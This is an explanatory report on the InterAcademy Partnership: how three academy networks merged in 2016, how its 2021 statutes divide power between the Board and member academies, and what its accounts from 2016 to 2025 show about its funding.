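# The InterAcademy Partnership: merger, governance, funding and science advice

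## How three academy networks became one

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) is a worldwide network of academies of science, medicine and engineering. At the end of 2025 it had 153 member academies, four regional networks (for Asia, Europe, the Americas and Africa) and secretariat offices in Trieste and Washington. It dates from March 2016, when three older bodies, the InterAcademy Panel, the InterAcademy Medical Panel and the InterAcademy Council, agreed to work under one name. Nearly all the evidence about the merger comes from the networks' own announcements, letters and annual reports, which document what the networks decided and when but contain little about who objected.

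### What an academy is, and why academies band together

An academy is a society of researchers who choose new members for the quality of their past work. When the InterAcademy Partnership (2016) announced its creation, it described academies as typically independent national institutions and called them "merit-based", meaning that their members come from among a country's leading scientists, doctors and engineers. Unlike a university, which awards degrees and employs people to teach and do research, an academy consists mostly of members who have jobs elsewhere. It can also, at least in principle, tell ministers that a policy rests on bad evidence, whereas a government agency carries out their policy.

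Some academies, however, run their own research institutes, as the Siberian Branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences does, and many depend on public money.

Academies had two main reasons to organise across borders. The first, according to the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities (2001) newsletter, was that the world as a whole had no source of scientific advice, while a president could ask a science adviser and a country could ask its national academy. The second was that many countries had a weak academy or none. Williams, in *Academy meets with IAMP secretariat in Trieste*, gives the example of South Africa, where scientists founded an academy in the 1990s with help from Britain's Royal Society and then had a channel to the governing party during the HIV/AIDS epidemic. By 2017 the networks had helped to create some 20 academies, most of them in Africa, according to slides by Lal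 (2017), a co-chair of the science network.

### The three predecessors

The InterAcademy Panel grew out of a "Science Summit" on population that fifteen academies organised in New Delhi in October 1993. Representatives of 58 academies signed its closing statement, which the US National Academy of Sciences published. The signatories believed that the summit was the first large joint undertaking by the world's academies, and they called for zero population growth "within the lifetime of our children". Bruce Alberts, who attended as a leader of the US academy, later recalled on his *InterAcademy Council* page that it had become obvious to him in New Delhi that the world needed far more of the openness and rationality of science.

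The Indian magazine *Down To Earth* reported in "Not merely a numbers game" (1993) that the African Academy of Sciences, one of the fifteen organisers of the New Delhi meeting, opposed the statement and issued its own. H. W. Okoth-Ogendo of the University of Nairobi complained that the text set a target for population growth but none for the quality of people's lives. The preface to the official statement does not mention this disagreement. Later announcements may have similar omissions, and there is no comparable press report to check them against.

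IAP says the Panel became an organisation in 1993. ICTP's *InterAcademy Panel Comes to Trieste* (2000), a notice from the physics centre that lent the Panel its first Italian offices, gives 1995, which fits the five years the secretariat had spent at the Royal Society in London by then. The Panel aimed to help academies cooperate, build up the weaker ones and give them all a stronger voice in debates that depend on science. It had 80 members in 2000, when a conference in Tokyo chose the Third World Academy of Sciences (TWAS, now The World Academy of Sciences) in Trieste as its new host.

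The same Tokyo gathering produced the InterAcademy Council. Academy leaders had suggested the idea in early 2000 at a meeting in Davos, held alongside the World Economic Forum. The Israel Academy counted 14 national academies at that meeting, while *Academies to Provide Science Advice to World Leaders* (2000), a Royal Society article reprinted in Chemistry International, gives the number as eleven and adds that the meeting asked four "wise men" to draft a constitution. The Panel's steering committee launched the new body on 14 May. The Science Council of Japan's Japanese-language record, *世界科学アカデミー会議の前後に開催された IAP関連会議* (2000), lists Alberts and Goverdhan Mehta of India as co-chairs, a board of fifteen academies, and a secretariat in the Netherlands. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, the Council became a foundation under Dutch law on 24 October 2000, with its office at the Royal Netherlands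 Academy of Arts and Sciences in Amsterdam.

The Panel was a membership network, while the Council produced studies on request for the United Nations, the World Bank and groups of governments. Agencies and foundations paid for each study, and volunteer experts wrote it. In the InterAcademy Council's *2005 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director* (2005), John Campbell describes one such study, on sustainable energy, which the governments of China and Brazil requested. An organising group set its scope and commissioned background papers, and the board then approved a panel of fifteen to draft a report for formal review. Although the Council was a separate legal entity, it drew its board from the Panel's members. Campbell explains that the Panel asked its members who wished to stand, the two governing bodies agreed on a list, and the Council's board approved it by a two-thirds vote. In 2005,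 ten academies stayed on the board and five were replaced.

The InterAcademy Medical Panel also began in May 2000. It brought together medical academies and the medical sections of science academies, 45 of them by 2004, according to the InterAcademy Panel's *News in May 2004* (2004). It aimed to improve health in the poorest countries, build capacity for medical research there, and give independent advice on health policy. The US National Institutes of Health housed its secretariat until 2004, when the secretariat moved to Trieste, next door to the InterAcademy Panel's. Williams puts the founding in the mid-2000s, perhaps confusing it with this move. By 2013 the Medical Panel had more than 70 members and two co-chairs, one of them from a richer country and the other from a poorer one.

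By then the three bodies were closely linked, and the merger was largely a reorganisation among academies that already sat on each other's committees. The InterAcademy Panel helped to fund the other two bodies and listed both in its annual report as affiliated networks. One coordinator in Trieste ran the secretariats of the two panels. According to Lal's slides, 52 of the 78 academies in the medical network in 2017 also belonged to the science network.

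### From a recommendation to a vote

The governing bodies of the three networks first met together in Washington in March 2011. A Development Advisory Committee, which the Panel and the Council had set up to review their work, proposed combining the three. This committee is almost certainly the "expert group" that IAP's presidents later credited with the idea. The Panel's co-chairs, Mohamed Hassan and Volker ter Meulen, wrote in the InterAcademy Panel's *Annual Report 2013* (2013) that the committee recommended a single entity because it would cause "less confusion to potential collaborators" and let the three speak to governments with one voice. The leaders took their first steps towards it in Amsterdam in June 2013.

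Funding was a consideration in the merger from the start. A fundraising consultancy had also reviewed the networks, and it presented its findings to the Panel's members in Rio de Janeiro in February 2013. The fullest account of what followed is a letter that the co-chairs of the Panel, the Council and the Medical Panel (2014) sent to all their members on 26 May 2014. They wrote that a greater impact would need additional funding, and that the consultants' major recommendation had been to show potential donors a united front and a united vision. The letter puts donors first, whereas public announcements from the same period emphasise governments and policy-makers as the audience for the single voice.

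The letter reported on a joint session in Rome ten days earlier, at which 50 representatives from 27 countries had agreed to create an umbrella body, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Governing boards of IAP, IAC and IAMP meet in Rome, Italy* (2014). The co-chairs said the three organisations would keep their own mandates and elected committees "for the time being". They aimed for a unified legal structure but planned no change to the existing legal entities in the near future, and nothing would take full effect until the members endorsed it. These assurances suggest that the co-chairs expected some academies to worry about losing their own network, although no letter from a worried academy has been found.

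The networks reached an agreement in principle in Rome. Their six co-chairs then drew up a memorandum of understanding in Berlin on 7 July 2014, according to the InterAcademy Panel's *Annual Report 2014* (2014). The co-chairs made themselves the umbrella body's steering committee and set up a ten-member board, made up of the six of them and one representative of each regional network. They also appointed two of the co-chairs, Hassan and Robbert Dijkgraaf of the Council, as presidents, who were to lead a fundraising campaign. The board first met in Paris that November.

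Later the same month, the co-chairs approached CAETS, the international council of engineering academies, saying they wanted to be inclusive. CAETS did not become a fourth component, but in 2016 it held an ex-officio seat on the board of the former InterAcademy Council, where it had been an observer in 2005.

The only outside doubt on record concerns overlap with other international science bodies. The International Council for Science (ICSU), an older federation of national science organisations and disciplinary unions, also claimed to speak for science globally. ICSU's *External Review Report 2014* (2014) called it essential to resolve "areas of lack of clarity and overlap" with the Panel, the Council and TWAS. It recommended that ICSU's leaders negotiate their own umbrella agreement with these bodies to divide up responsibilities. This criticism applied to ICSU as much as to the academies,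 and it did not challenge the case for merging the three networks. But it bears on the claim that a merger would give science one voice, because joining the networks would remove the confusion among them without reducing their overlap with ICSU. The academies did at least keep ICSU informed, presenting their plan to its general assembly in September 2014.

The three governing bodies met again in New Delhi on 28 and 29 September 2015. They reviewed the umbrella's draft statutes and its strategic plan, and the InterAcademy Partnership (2015) announced an agreement on the structure and new names for the three networks. The announcement describes New Delhi as the third joint meeting, after Washington and Rome, and leaves out Amsterdam.

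The formal decision came on 2 March 2016 in Hermanus, South Africa. According to the founding announcement, the general assembly of the science network, the former InterAcademy Panel, made the decision, but according to Lal's slides, the members of all three networks voted. Overlapping membership probably explains the difference, since many academies in the room belonged to two networks, but the medical network's own general assembly did not meet until September, in Beijing. The assembly in Hermanus approved the merger, but none of these accounts gives a tally or mentions a vote against, so it is unknown whether the vote was unanimous or close. McGrath (2016), in *IAP Annual Report 2015*, counted some 200 participants from nearly 80 academies, the largest gathering of academies up to then, but that figure is for the conference just before the assembly and is not a count of votes.

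In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), its presidents, by then Dijkgraaf and Depei Liu, looked back on their reasons for the merger. All three networks gave policy advice, and the presidents argued that coordinating their messages would make them more effective and that senior decision-makers would come to recognise a single "brand". They said the benefits were already visible and cited three externally funded projects as evidence.

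The evidence that the merger attracted funding is weak. Ter Meulen announced the largest project, a German-funded study of food and agriculture, at the Paris meeting in November 2014, sixteen months before the merger vote, and the grant went to the German national academy. The prospect of a united network may have appealed to the German ministry, but the academy might equally have won the money without it.

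### An umbrella with three names under it

In 2016 the academies created a layer on top of the existing networks. Each network kept its legal status, administration, executive committee and projects "for the time being", a phrase used in both the 2014 letter and the founding announcement. TWAS (2016), the host in Trieste, reported that the three had merged and that each would keep its autonomy in governance and projects. The UK Academy of Medical Sciences' *InterAcademy Partnership* page calls the change a rebranding for closer cooperation, which is more accurate than calling it a merger.

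IAP's first annual report lists an executive committee for science with eleven member academies, another for health with nine, and a board of fifteen for the former Council, each with its own pair of co-chairs. The science network's accounts are in dollars and the former Council's are in euros.

The names changed more than the organisations did:

| Founded | Original name | Name under the umbrella | Secretariat |
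|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | InterAcademy Panel | IAP for Science | London, then Trieste |
| 2000 | InterAcademy Medical Panel | IAP for Health | Washington, then Trieste |
| 2000 | InterAcademy Council | IAP for Research, later IAP for Policy | Amsterdam, then Washington |

Two of these changes still confuse readers of the documents. The InterAcademy Panel had long used the initials IAP, and by 2013 it had dropped its full name and called itself "IAP – the global network of science academies". The co-chairs chose the name InterAcademy Partnership partly to keep a familiar acronym. In papers from before 2014, "IAP" means only the network of science academies, but in papers from 2014 and 2015 it can mean either that network or the Partnership, sometimes on the same page.

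It is also unclear when the former Council, which changed its name twice, moved from Amsterdam to the US National Academy of Sciences. The annual report for 2016 already places it there, but the Australian Academy of Science's *Academy contributes to new international partnership* describes the move as still under discussion in September 2016 and due the following year.

The arrangement, described as "for the time being", lasted for some years. The InterAcademy Partnership's undated *History* page says IAP is still "working towards unifying" its three networks, and uses the later name for the Council. The website of IYBSSD 2022, an international year of basic sciences, lists two presidents of IAP and, below them, separate co-chairs for policy, science and health. The co-chairs had named a unified structure as an aim in 2014, but IAP adopted one only with the statutes of 2021, which replaced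 the three sets of committees.

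## What the statutes say about who decides

Under the 2021 statutes, a Board of six people makes IAP's final decisions. Member academies vote on strategy, new members and candidates for leadership, but formally those votes only advise the Board. IAP nevertheless tells the public that its members elect its leaders, and in practice the Board seems to follow their votes.

IAP presented a first draft of its new statutes at its General Assembly in Songdo, South Korea, in April 2019. According to the timeline in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Statutes v. III* (2021), the six co-chairs then discussed the draft in Paris, US legal counsel revised it, and the old committees, the regional networks and the member academies commented on it between January 2020 and June 2021. The final text went to an electronic vote, and a majority of member academies endorsed it in August 2021, according to the InterAcademy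 Partnership's *IAP members approve new statutes* (2021). These statutes still applied in 2025, when the InterAcademy Partnership's *Call for Candidates for IAP Leadership* (2025) cited them as the basis for that year's elections.

### An association and a corporation

The name InterAcademy Partnership refers both to an association of academies, whose rules are the statutes, and to IAP Inc., a US nonprofit corporation that dates from 2016 and has its own bylaws and articles of incorporation. Under two footnotes to the statutes, the corporation's documents prevail over the statutes in any conflict, and the statutes do not control IAP Inc.'s activities except where specifically stated.

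An academy that wants to know its rights therefore needs the bylaws. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Governance* page links to the statutes, a code of conduct and a conflict-of-interest policy, but not to the bylaws. IAP Inc. has told the US tax authorities that it provides its governing documents on request.

The best public substitute is the corporation's 2022 tax return, which appears on Siviq's *Interacademy Partnership Inc* page, part of a website about US nonprofits. According to the return, the members of IAP Inc. are networks of academies rather than individual academies. The seven expected members are the three networks that merged in 2016 and the four regional networks. Some of the seven are "executive members", and each of these picks two of its leaders for the board. The return does not name the executive members, but they are almost certainly the three networks that merged,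 since three networks with two seats each would give six co-chairs.

This wording looks out of date. It describes the science network as "expected to become" IAP for Science, which happened in 2016, and by the end of 2022 the new statutes had replaced the committees of all three networks. More likely, IAP Inc. changed its bylaws but kept copying an old description into its returns, though the bylaws may still give board seats to networks that no longer have separate leaders. Only the bylaws could settle this. The return also lists seven voting board members where the statutes have six, probably because it includes the treasurer.

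Under Article 3 of the statutes, the General Assembly "shall advise" the Board on strategies and policies, new members, nominations, the choice of host academies and changes to the statutes. Article 4 gives the Board "overall IAP oversight and decision-making powers" and requires it to "give deference" to the Assembly's votes and the Advisory Committee's advice. The Board must also ask for the academies' opinions before it decides anything that affects their "vital interests". The statutes don't define "deference" or "vital interests". Presumably deference means the Board should follow a vote unless it has a good reason not to, but the Board itself would judge whether the reason was good enough. There is no known case of it overriding the Assembly.

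Lawyers probably influenced this arrangement. The statutes describe the Board as the "specified fiduciary" of IAP Inc., which means its members have a legal duty to look after the corporation's interests. Directors with that duty cannot easily promise to obey an outside assembly.

### Who can join, and what a vote is worth

Any national, regional or global academy of science, engineering or medicine can apply if it elects its own members on merit and does not exclude people on ideological, ethnic, religious or similar grounds. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Membership Application Form* (2025) also sets other conditions, including legal registration, procedures for conflicts of interest and a code of conduct (or a willingness to adopt IAP's). None of its eight criteria requires independence from government, so an academy that depends heavily on its government could still qualify. The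 form does include questions about an academy's budget, funding sources and government links, which reviewers can consider.

Applications go to the secretariat and a membership committee, then to the Board, which can grant provisional membership, and finally to a vote of the members. Under the terms of reference in the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Membership Review Committee 2026-2028* (2026), the Board chooses the committee's nine members, and only the applications it approves go on to the Assembly. The Assembly therefore cannot admit an academy that the Board has rejected.

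By its own count, the InterAcademy Partnership has grown slowly, from 135 member academies in 2016 to more than 140 in 2021 and "some 150" in 2023 (InterAcademy Partnership, 2023). *Annual Report 2025* (McGrath, Kosti and Koelbl) lists 153, including new members from Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Mali and Venezuela.

Each academy has one vote, whatever its size. Since medical and engineering academies join separately, some countries have more votes than others. Argentina, Belgium, South Korea and Venezuela have three member academies each, the United States and Britain have two, and most countries have one. Regional and global academies, such as TWAS and the Global Young Academy, have nine more votes.

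Eleven young academies, which are societies of early-career researchers, joined IAP in 2025 as "young affiliates", a category the Board itself created. The Board's policy paper, *Affiliation of Young Academies under the Young Affiliates Category*, bars affiliates from voting in IAP's elections and from nominating anyone to its governing bodies. They need only the Board's approval to join.

### Quorums and majorities

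The General Assembly can take formal decisions at a meeting only if 60% of all member academies take part, in person or online. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, and changes to the statutes need two-thirds. With 153 members, the numbers come out as follows:

| | Academies needed | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | 92 | 60% |
| Ordinary decision, if all 92 vote | 47 | 31% |
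| Change to the statutes, if all 92 vote | 62 | 41% |

Abstentions do not count as votes, so the thresholds can fall further. If 20 of the 92 abstain, 37 academies can pass an ordinary decision and 48 can amend the statutes.

Members can also vote electronically between meetings, and an academy that does not reply counts as abstaining. The statutes apply the 60% quorum to meetings, and it is unclear whether electronic ballots need one too. If not, and only 60 academies reply, 40 of them, about a quarter of the membership, could pass an amendment to the statutes. The Board would still have to approve it, so even a unanimous Assembly could not reduce the Board's powers without the Board's consent.

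The Assembly normally meets once every three years. Thirty academies, about a fifth of the membership, can request an extraordinary meeting, but the statutes say only that the co-presidents "may" convene one.

### How the Board takes office

The Board consists of six co-chairs, three from high-income countries and three from low- or middle-income countries. One from each group serves as co-president. A term runs from one regular Assembly to the next, and nobody may serve more than two terms in a row.

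Under Article 4, the sitting Board sets up a Nominations Committee a year before the Assembly, which may consist of outgoing members of the Board and the Advisory Committee. The committee invites nominations from the academies and prepares a slate. The Assembly reviews the nominees and approves a final slate of at least six. The "IAP Inc. Board will consider this slate and elect the Co-Chairs," so on paper the outgoing Board elects its successors.

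IAP describes the process differently. In their annual report, McGrath and colleagues call the Board "elected by our member academies", and the InterAcademy Partnership (2022) said much the same after the first election under the new statutes. The timetable in the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Elections* (2025) also resembles an ordinary election. Each academy named one delegate, who received a personal voting link. The committee prepared the slates in May, and the academies voted online in July. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) announced the winners on 7 August, four months before the Assembly met in Cairo, and did not mention a vote by the Board.

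Both descriptions can be accurate. If the academies' ballot produces six names, three from each income group, the Board only has to ratify them, and "elected by our member academies" is a fair summary. The difference would matter in a dispute, because the statutes would let the Board choose among the nominees if there were more than six. If the bylaws still match the tax return and have the networks pick the directors, the bylaws would override both the statutes and the ballot.

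It is harder to tell how much choice the academies had in 2025. The announcement names the winners but does not give the number of candidates or the turnout, although in it the president of Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, a member academy, mentioned "high participation". The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) had extended the deadline for nominations by two weeks to get "a strong and diverse pool of candidates", which suggests the first batch was small or lopsided. Masresha Fetene, then a co-president, signed the InterAcademy Partnership's *Call for Nominations for IAP Leadership* (2025) as chair of the Nominations Committee, and three of his five colleagues on the Board later won second terms. The statutes allow this arrangement, but it gives sitting leaders a say in who can stand against them.

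The current Board took office on 11 December 2025 and serves until the next Assembly, due in 2028:

| Co-chair | Academy | Income group | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Hamburg (co-president) | National Academy of Medicine, USA | High | Second |
| Stephanie Burton (co-president) | Academy of Science of South Africa | Low or middle | Second |
| Gianfranco Pacchioni | Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy | High | Second |
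| Marileen Dogterom | Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences | High | First |
| Helena Bonciani Nader | Brazilian Academy of Sciences | Low or middle | First |
| Carmencita Padilla | National Academy of Science and Technology, Philippines | Low or middle | First |

Co-chairs serve in their individual capacity, according to the call for candidates, while committee members represent their academies.

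### The committees

The Advisory Committee advises the Board on strategy, programmes and budgets. It has twelve seats, while the three committees it replaced together had 35. Five seats go to elected members, four to representatives of the regional networks, and three to academies in the countries that host IAP's offices (the Lincei, TWAS and the US National Academy of Sciences). When the statutes passed, Richard Catlow, then a co-president, played down the change, telling IAP's news service that the statutes codified the more inclusive way the network already worked.

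The Nominations Committee must nominate more academies from low- and middle-income countries than from high-income ones, counting the hosts' seats. In 2025, candidates from Italy, the Netherlands and Australia won three of the five elected seats. Together with the seats of the Lincei and the US academy, that gave high-income countries at least five of the eight elected and host seats. This did not necessarily break the rule, which applies to the list of nominees and not to the result. High-income countries also won three of the five elected seats in 2022.

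Three programme committees cover capacity building, policy advice, and communication, education and outreach. Each has ten elected members, and the co-chairs come from the Board and the Advisory Committee. Under the statutes, the committees' main role is to help the co-chairs raise money, but they also review activities and propose new ones. By the World Bank's income classification, seven of the ten elected members on each committee come from low- or middle-income countries, one more than the statutes prescribe for a committee of ten.

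Under the statutes, these seats belong to academies, whose presidents should attend or send another of their leaders. In practice, IAP elects named individuals, and one academy can hold several seats. McGrath and colleagues list seven of the thirty elected members under the Global Young Academy, including four of the ten on capacity building. Early-career researchers are therefore more present on IAP's committees than one would expect from the limits on young affiliates.

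### The regional networks

The regional networks are separate organisations with their own members and leaders. An academy can belong to one without joining IAP, as Academia Europaea does in Europe. IAP's application form includes a question about regional network membership but does not require it.

| Network | Members in 2025 | Representative on the Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Association of Academies and Societies of Sciences in Asia (AASSA) | 32 academies and societies in Asia and Oceania | Ahmet Nuri Yurdusev |
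| European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC) | 25 national academies from EU countries, with Norway, Switzerland and the UK, plus Academia Europaea | Lise Øvreås |
| Inter-American Network of Academies of Sciences (IANAS) | 22 | Karen Strier |
| Network of African Science Academies (NASAC) | 32 senior and 7 young academies | Ekanem Ikpi Braide |

The networks do different work. EASAC mostly writes policy reports for European institutions. NASAC, which began in Nairobi in 2001, also helps scientists found academies in African countries that have none, and gives new academies small grants. AASSA holds symposia with its members and pays for young women scientists to attend conferences.

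IANAS has the most recent rules, which its members adopted in Mexico City in September 2025. Its *Statutes* (2025) describe it as a creation of the academies of the Americas "in the spirit of" IAP and do not suggest that it is a branch. At the same meeting, members chose Strier, from the United States, and Alberto Gago of Peru as co-chairs, and the Brazilian Academy of Sciences to host the secretariat.

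Each network appoints its own representative to the Advisory Committee, so IAP's members have no vote on these four seats. The 2014 plan also gave each network a seat on the umbrella organization's board, but the present Board has no seats reserved for networks. Nader moved from IANAS's seat on the Advisory Committee to the Board in 2025 through the general election.

### Two offices and two sets of rules

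IAP Inc. reported no employees in its 2022 tax return. The people who do IAP's daily work are on the staff of its hosts.

The Trieste office is on the ICTP campus, according to TWAS's *Associated organizations* page. TWAS hosts the office, but UNESCO administers and staffs it and treats it as one of its own "programme units". UNESCO took charge of TWAS's funds and personnel under a 1991 agreement, according to *The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS)*, a profile on the development news site Devex. IAP's Trieste office has a similar arrangement, which rests on an agreement between UNESCO and the Italian government, according to SiS FVG, the network of research institutions in the surrounding region. The US National Academy of Sciences hosts the Washington office. At the end of 2025, Trieste had five staff and Washington had three.

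Under Article 7, the hosts appoint the staff, and the secretariat follows the hosts' procedures, including those for handling money and reporting to donors. One office therefore works by the rules of a UN agency and the other by those of an American academy. The Board gives "overall guidance" to both offices and must approve the agreement with each host on services and costs. A host's term lasts at least three years and renews automatically unless the Board decides, at least a year ahead, to propose a replacement. The Assembly cannot start the replacement process.

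The staff probably have more influence than the statutes suggest. They organise the meetings, manage the projects and prepare the financial reports, and they work far longer hours than the people they answer to. The 2022 tax return lists an average of one hour a week for each board member and thirty for Ourania Kosti, the executive director in Washington. The hosts' countries are also well represented in the leadership. The United States and Italy have seats on the Advisory Committee and a co-chair each on the Board, and the treasurer, Cherry Murray, comes from the US National Academy of Sciences.

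Peter McGrath was still coordinator of the Trieste office at the end of 2025. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Antonella di Trapani appointed IAP Coordinator* (2026) named di Trapani to the post from 1 September 2026. She has a doctorate in chemistry and came from the United Nations University in Paris, where she worked on science diplomacy and digital technologies. She earlier held positions and assignments with the OECD, the G20 and the European Commission. The announcement describes the appointment as IAP's own, although UNESCO staffs the office.

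## What the accounts show about who pays

The Italian government pays for most of IAP. In 2025 its foreign ministry gave $746,879, or 88% of the new money the two secretariat offices received. The US National Academy of Sciences pays part of the Washington office's costs, foundations give grants for particular projects, and a few member academies make voluntary contributions. IAP spent nearly twice its new income in 2025 and covered the gap from its balances.

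Most of these figures come from the financial summaries in IAP's own annual reports. The US tax returns of IAP Inc. and an Italian government decree provide a partial check on them.

### Income and spending in 2025

Each office keeps its own accounts. UNESCO administers the money in Trieste, while the Washington accounts combine IAP Inc.'s money with the host academy's contribution. McGrath and colleagues give these figures for 2025:

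| US dollars | Trieste | Washington | Both offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on 1 January | 784,452 | 553,958 | 1,338,410 |
| New income | 819,957 | 59,241 | 849,198 |
| Spending | 1,218,307 | 471,820 | 1,660,127 |
| Savings on earlier commitments | 11,812 | none listed | 11,812 |
| Balance on 31 December | 397,914 | 141,378 | 539,292 |

The last column leaves out $30,000 that IAP Inc. passed to Trieste, which would otherwise count twice.

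The final line of each office's accounts gives the money left at the end of the year, but its label, "excess (shortfall) of income over expenditure", makes it look as if each had a surplus. Trieste spent about $398,000 more than it received and Washington about $413,000 more. Their combined balance fell by 60%, from $1.34 million to $0.54 million. Trieste also has a separate reserve for payments to departing staff, which held $150,460 at the end of the year.

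### Italy's contribution

Italy's support rests on a law. Dickson reported on the news site SciDev.Net that parliament had committed the country to long-term funding for TWAS and the InterAcademy Panel, provided both stayed in Italy. In a decree of 5 May 2025, the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) authorised €658,000 for TWAS as a compulsory contribution to fund IAP's activities.

If the condition in the law still applies, moving the office out of Italy could cost IAP most of its income, so Trieste's position is much safer than the statutes' rules on replacing hosts suggest. The host, TWAS, also depends on the Italian foreign ministry, which its *Annual Report 2024* names as the source of its core funding.

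Giuseppe Pastorelli, a senior official at the ministry, said at a course in Trieste that Italy hosts and funds TWAS and IAP because science diplomacy is "a strategic instrument for peace, prosperity, and sustainable development", according to SiS FVG.

Italy's contribution is probably a fixed sum in euros. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) reported $710,583 from Italy in 2024, about $36,000 less than in 2025. The exchange rate most likely explains the rise, since €658,000 comes to $710,583 at €0.926 to the dollar and to $746,879 at €0.881. A fixed sum buys less each year as prices rise.

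In 2016 Italy gave $808,252 to IAP for Science, the former InterAcademy Panel. This was 67% of the year's new income of $1,200,618, the sum of the individual entries in the accounts. The InterAcademy Partnership printed a total of $1,282,938, which does not match those entries. The entries are more reliable than the printed total because they produce the correct closing balance.

Italy provided 83% of Trieste's new income in 2022–2023 and in 2024, and 91% in 2025. Other donors were giving less, while Italy's contribution had not grown, at least in dollars. In 2016 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation gave $212,314 and the Volkswagen Foundation $112,740, both as one-off grants to strengthen the secretariat. In 2025 Trieste's only other income was the $30,000 from IAP Inc. and $43,078 from investments. The comparison with 2016 is rough because that year's accounts cover only the science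 network, while the later ones cover the whole Trieste office.

### The Washington office and the foundations

The US National Academy of Sciences contributed $136,233 to the Washington office in 2023 and $234,168 in 2024. Each amount equals the office's staff salaries for that year to the dollar, so the academy seems to have covered the salaries and little else. The Dutch academy did the same for the former InterAcademy Council in 2016, giving €63,750, exactly the amount under "personnel" in the Council's separate accounts.

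In 2025 the US academy's contribution fell to $49,327, less than the $75,722 the office spent on salaries. McGrath and colleagues name two of the academy's endowments as sources of support for the office but don't explain the drop.

Foundations pay for most of the rest. Simons Foundation International has supported the office's running costs for several years, and IAP Inc. has passed some of its money on to Trieste: $91,000 in 2022–2023, $60,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. The National Academies' *InterAcademy Partnership (IAP)* page also lists "National Academy of Sciences W.K. Kellogg" as a sponsor, presumably one of the academy's own funds. Other donors support single projects. For example, the ClimateWorks Foundation paid for a study of transport in Africa, and the Henry Luce Foundation paid for work on sexual harassment in universities.

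These grants are hard to trace through the accounts. McGrath and colleagues thank the Luce Foundation, the Commonwealth Fund, the Royal Society and Simons for their support in 2025, yet the accounts list only $9,889 of income under "projects and administration". Either IAP Inc. recorded most of the money in earlier years or another organisation holds it.

The tax returns help to explain this. Siviq gives the following figures, which leave out the US academy's contribution:

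| Year | IAP Inc.'s income ($) | Spending ($) | Net assets at year end ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,243,394 | 746,961 | 496,450 |
| 2019 | 122,061 | 514,570 | 103,941 |
| 2020 | 847,022 | 198,660 | 752,303 |
| 2021 | 64,949 | 406,527 | 410,725 |
| 2022 | 1,810,122 | 709,547 | 1,511,300 |
| 2023 | 112,355 | 685,972 | 937,683 |
| 2024 | 214,980 | 586,052 | 591,611 |

IAP Inc. uses accrual accounting, so it can record a grant as income when a donor promises it, even if the money arrives later. A large grant therefore produces a big surplus in one year and deficits in some later years. At the end of 2022, donors still owed IAP Inc. $1.01 million. They had also restricted $1.28 million of its $1.51 million in net assets to particular purposes or periods, leaving little as a general reserve.

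The corporation also depends on a few donors. Large private donors provided at least 60% of its income between 2018 and 2022. The public copy of the return omits their names.

### Was 2025 unusual?

A deficit was normal for the Washington office, which had also spent more than it received in 2023 and 2024, by $573,617 and $383,725. But this time no new large grant arrived. IAP Inc. took in at least $0.8 million in each of 2018, 2020 and 2022, but only $214,980 in 2024 and, on the same basis, less than $10,000 in 2025. Its balance had been even lower at the end of 2019 but recovered the next year.

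Some figures in the sources conflict. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) wrote that the Washington office received $414,824 in 2023, but the table in the same report shows $248,588, which fits the closing balance and the tax return. Net assets at the end of 2024 are about $38,000 higher in the tax return than the balance in the annual report. Neither difference changes the trend.

Trieste's deficit was less typical. The office spent $1.66 million in 2022 and 2023 combined, slightly less than it received. It spent $824,843 in 2024 and 48% more in 2025, when IAP also had to organise a General Assembly.

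At least part of this was planned. UNESCO budgets two years at a time, and the approved budget for 2024–2025 was $2.48 million. That was more than the opening balance and both years' new income combined ($2.36 million), so whoever approved it must have expected either to use up the office's savings or to find new donors. In the end the office spent $2.04 million.

IAP cannot spend as much in 2026 as it did in 2025 without new money. If Italy gives the same amount as in 2025 and nobody else gives anything, the two offices will have about $1.29 million, including their remaining balances, but matching 2025 spending would take $1.66 million. The Washington office is in the weaker position, because its balance would cover less than four months of spending at the 2025 rate. Costs should fall somewhat in a year without a General Assembly, and project spending normally ends when a grant does.

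There is little news about funding in 2026. Lamberto Moruzzi, who directs scientific, space and sports diplomacy at the Italian foreign ministry, visited IAP's Trieste office on 29 January. According to TWAS (2026), the meeting was about science diplomacy and support for researchers in developing countries. No decree for the 2026 contribution and no large new foundation grant has been found.

### What the members pay

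IAP's accounts list no membership dues. In 2016 four academies made voluntary contributions to the science network: $50,000 from the Royal Society, $5,000 from the Israel Academy, $2,000 from the Turkish Academy of Sciences and $975 from the Australian Academy of Science. Together these came to 5% of that year's new income. Of the 135 members, the annual report names eight that had made voluntary membership contributions since 2013 and another eight that had pledged money to the fundraising campaign.

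The International Science Council, the successor to ICSU, is by contrast "financed principally through annual membership dues" and also receives grants, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). To replace Italy's contribution with dues, each of IAP's 153 members would have to pay an average of about $4,900 a year. A rich academy could easily pay that, but a new academy in a poor country might have to leave.

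Free membership probably makes IAP more inclusive, but it gives members less leverage because they have no dues to withhold if the Board ignores their votes.

### What the money buys

Staff are the largest cost in Trieste. The office spent $494,658 on them in 2025, or 41% of its total, up from $384,202 in 2024. In 2016 the science network spent $226,314, well below its budget because of staff changes that year. Washington spent $146,163 on "administration" in 2025, about twice its salary bill. The accounts do not define the term, but it may include fees for people IAP Inc. does not employ directly.

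The Trieste office also pays "management costs", which come to exactly 7% of its other spending in every set of accounts from 2022 to 2025. This is presumably UNESCO's charge for administering the money. It came to $79,702 in 2025, more than the office spent on its programme for young physicians.

The regional networks receive less than they used to. IAP for Science spent $398,000 on regional programmes in 2016. The Trieste office spent $326,510 over 2022 and 2023 together, $180,000 in 2024 and $254,122 in 2025. That is an average of about $190,000 a year, less than half the 2016 figure even before adjusting for inflation. The budget was higher, at $520,000 for each two-year period, and the accounts don't show why so much of it went unspent or how much each network received.

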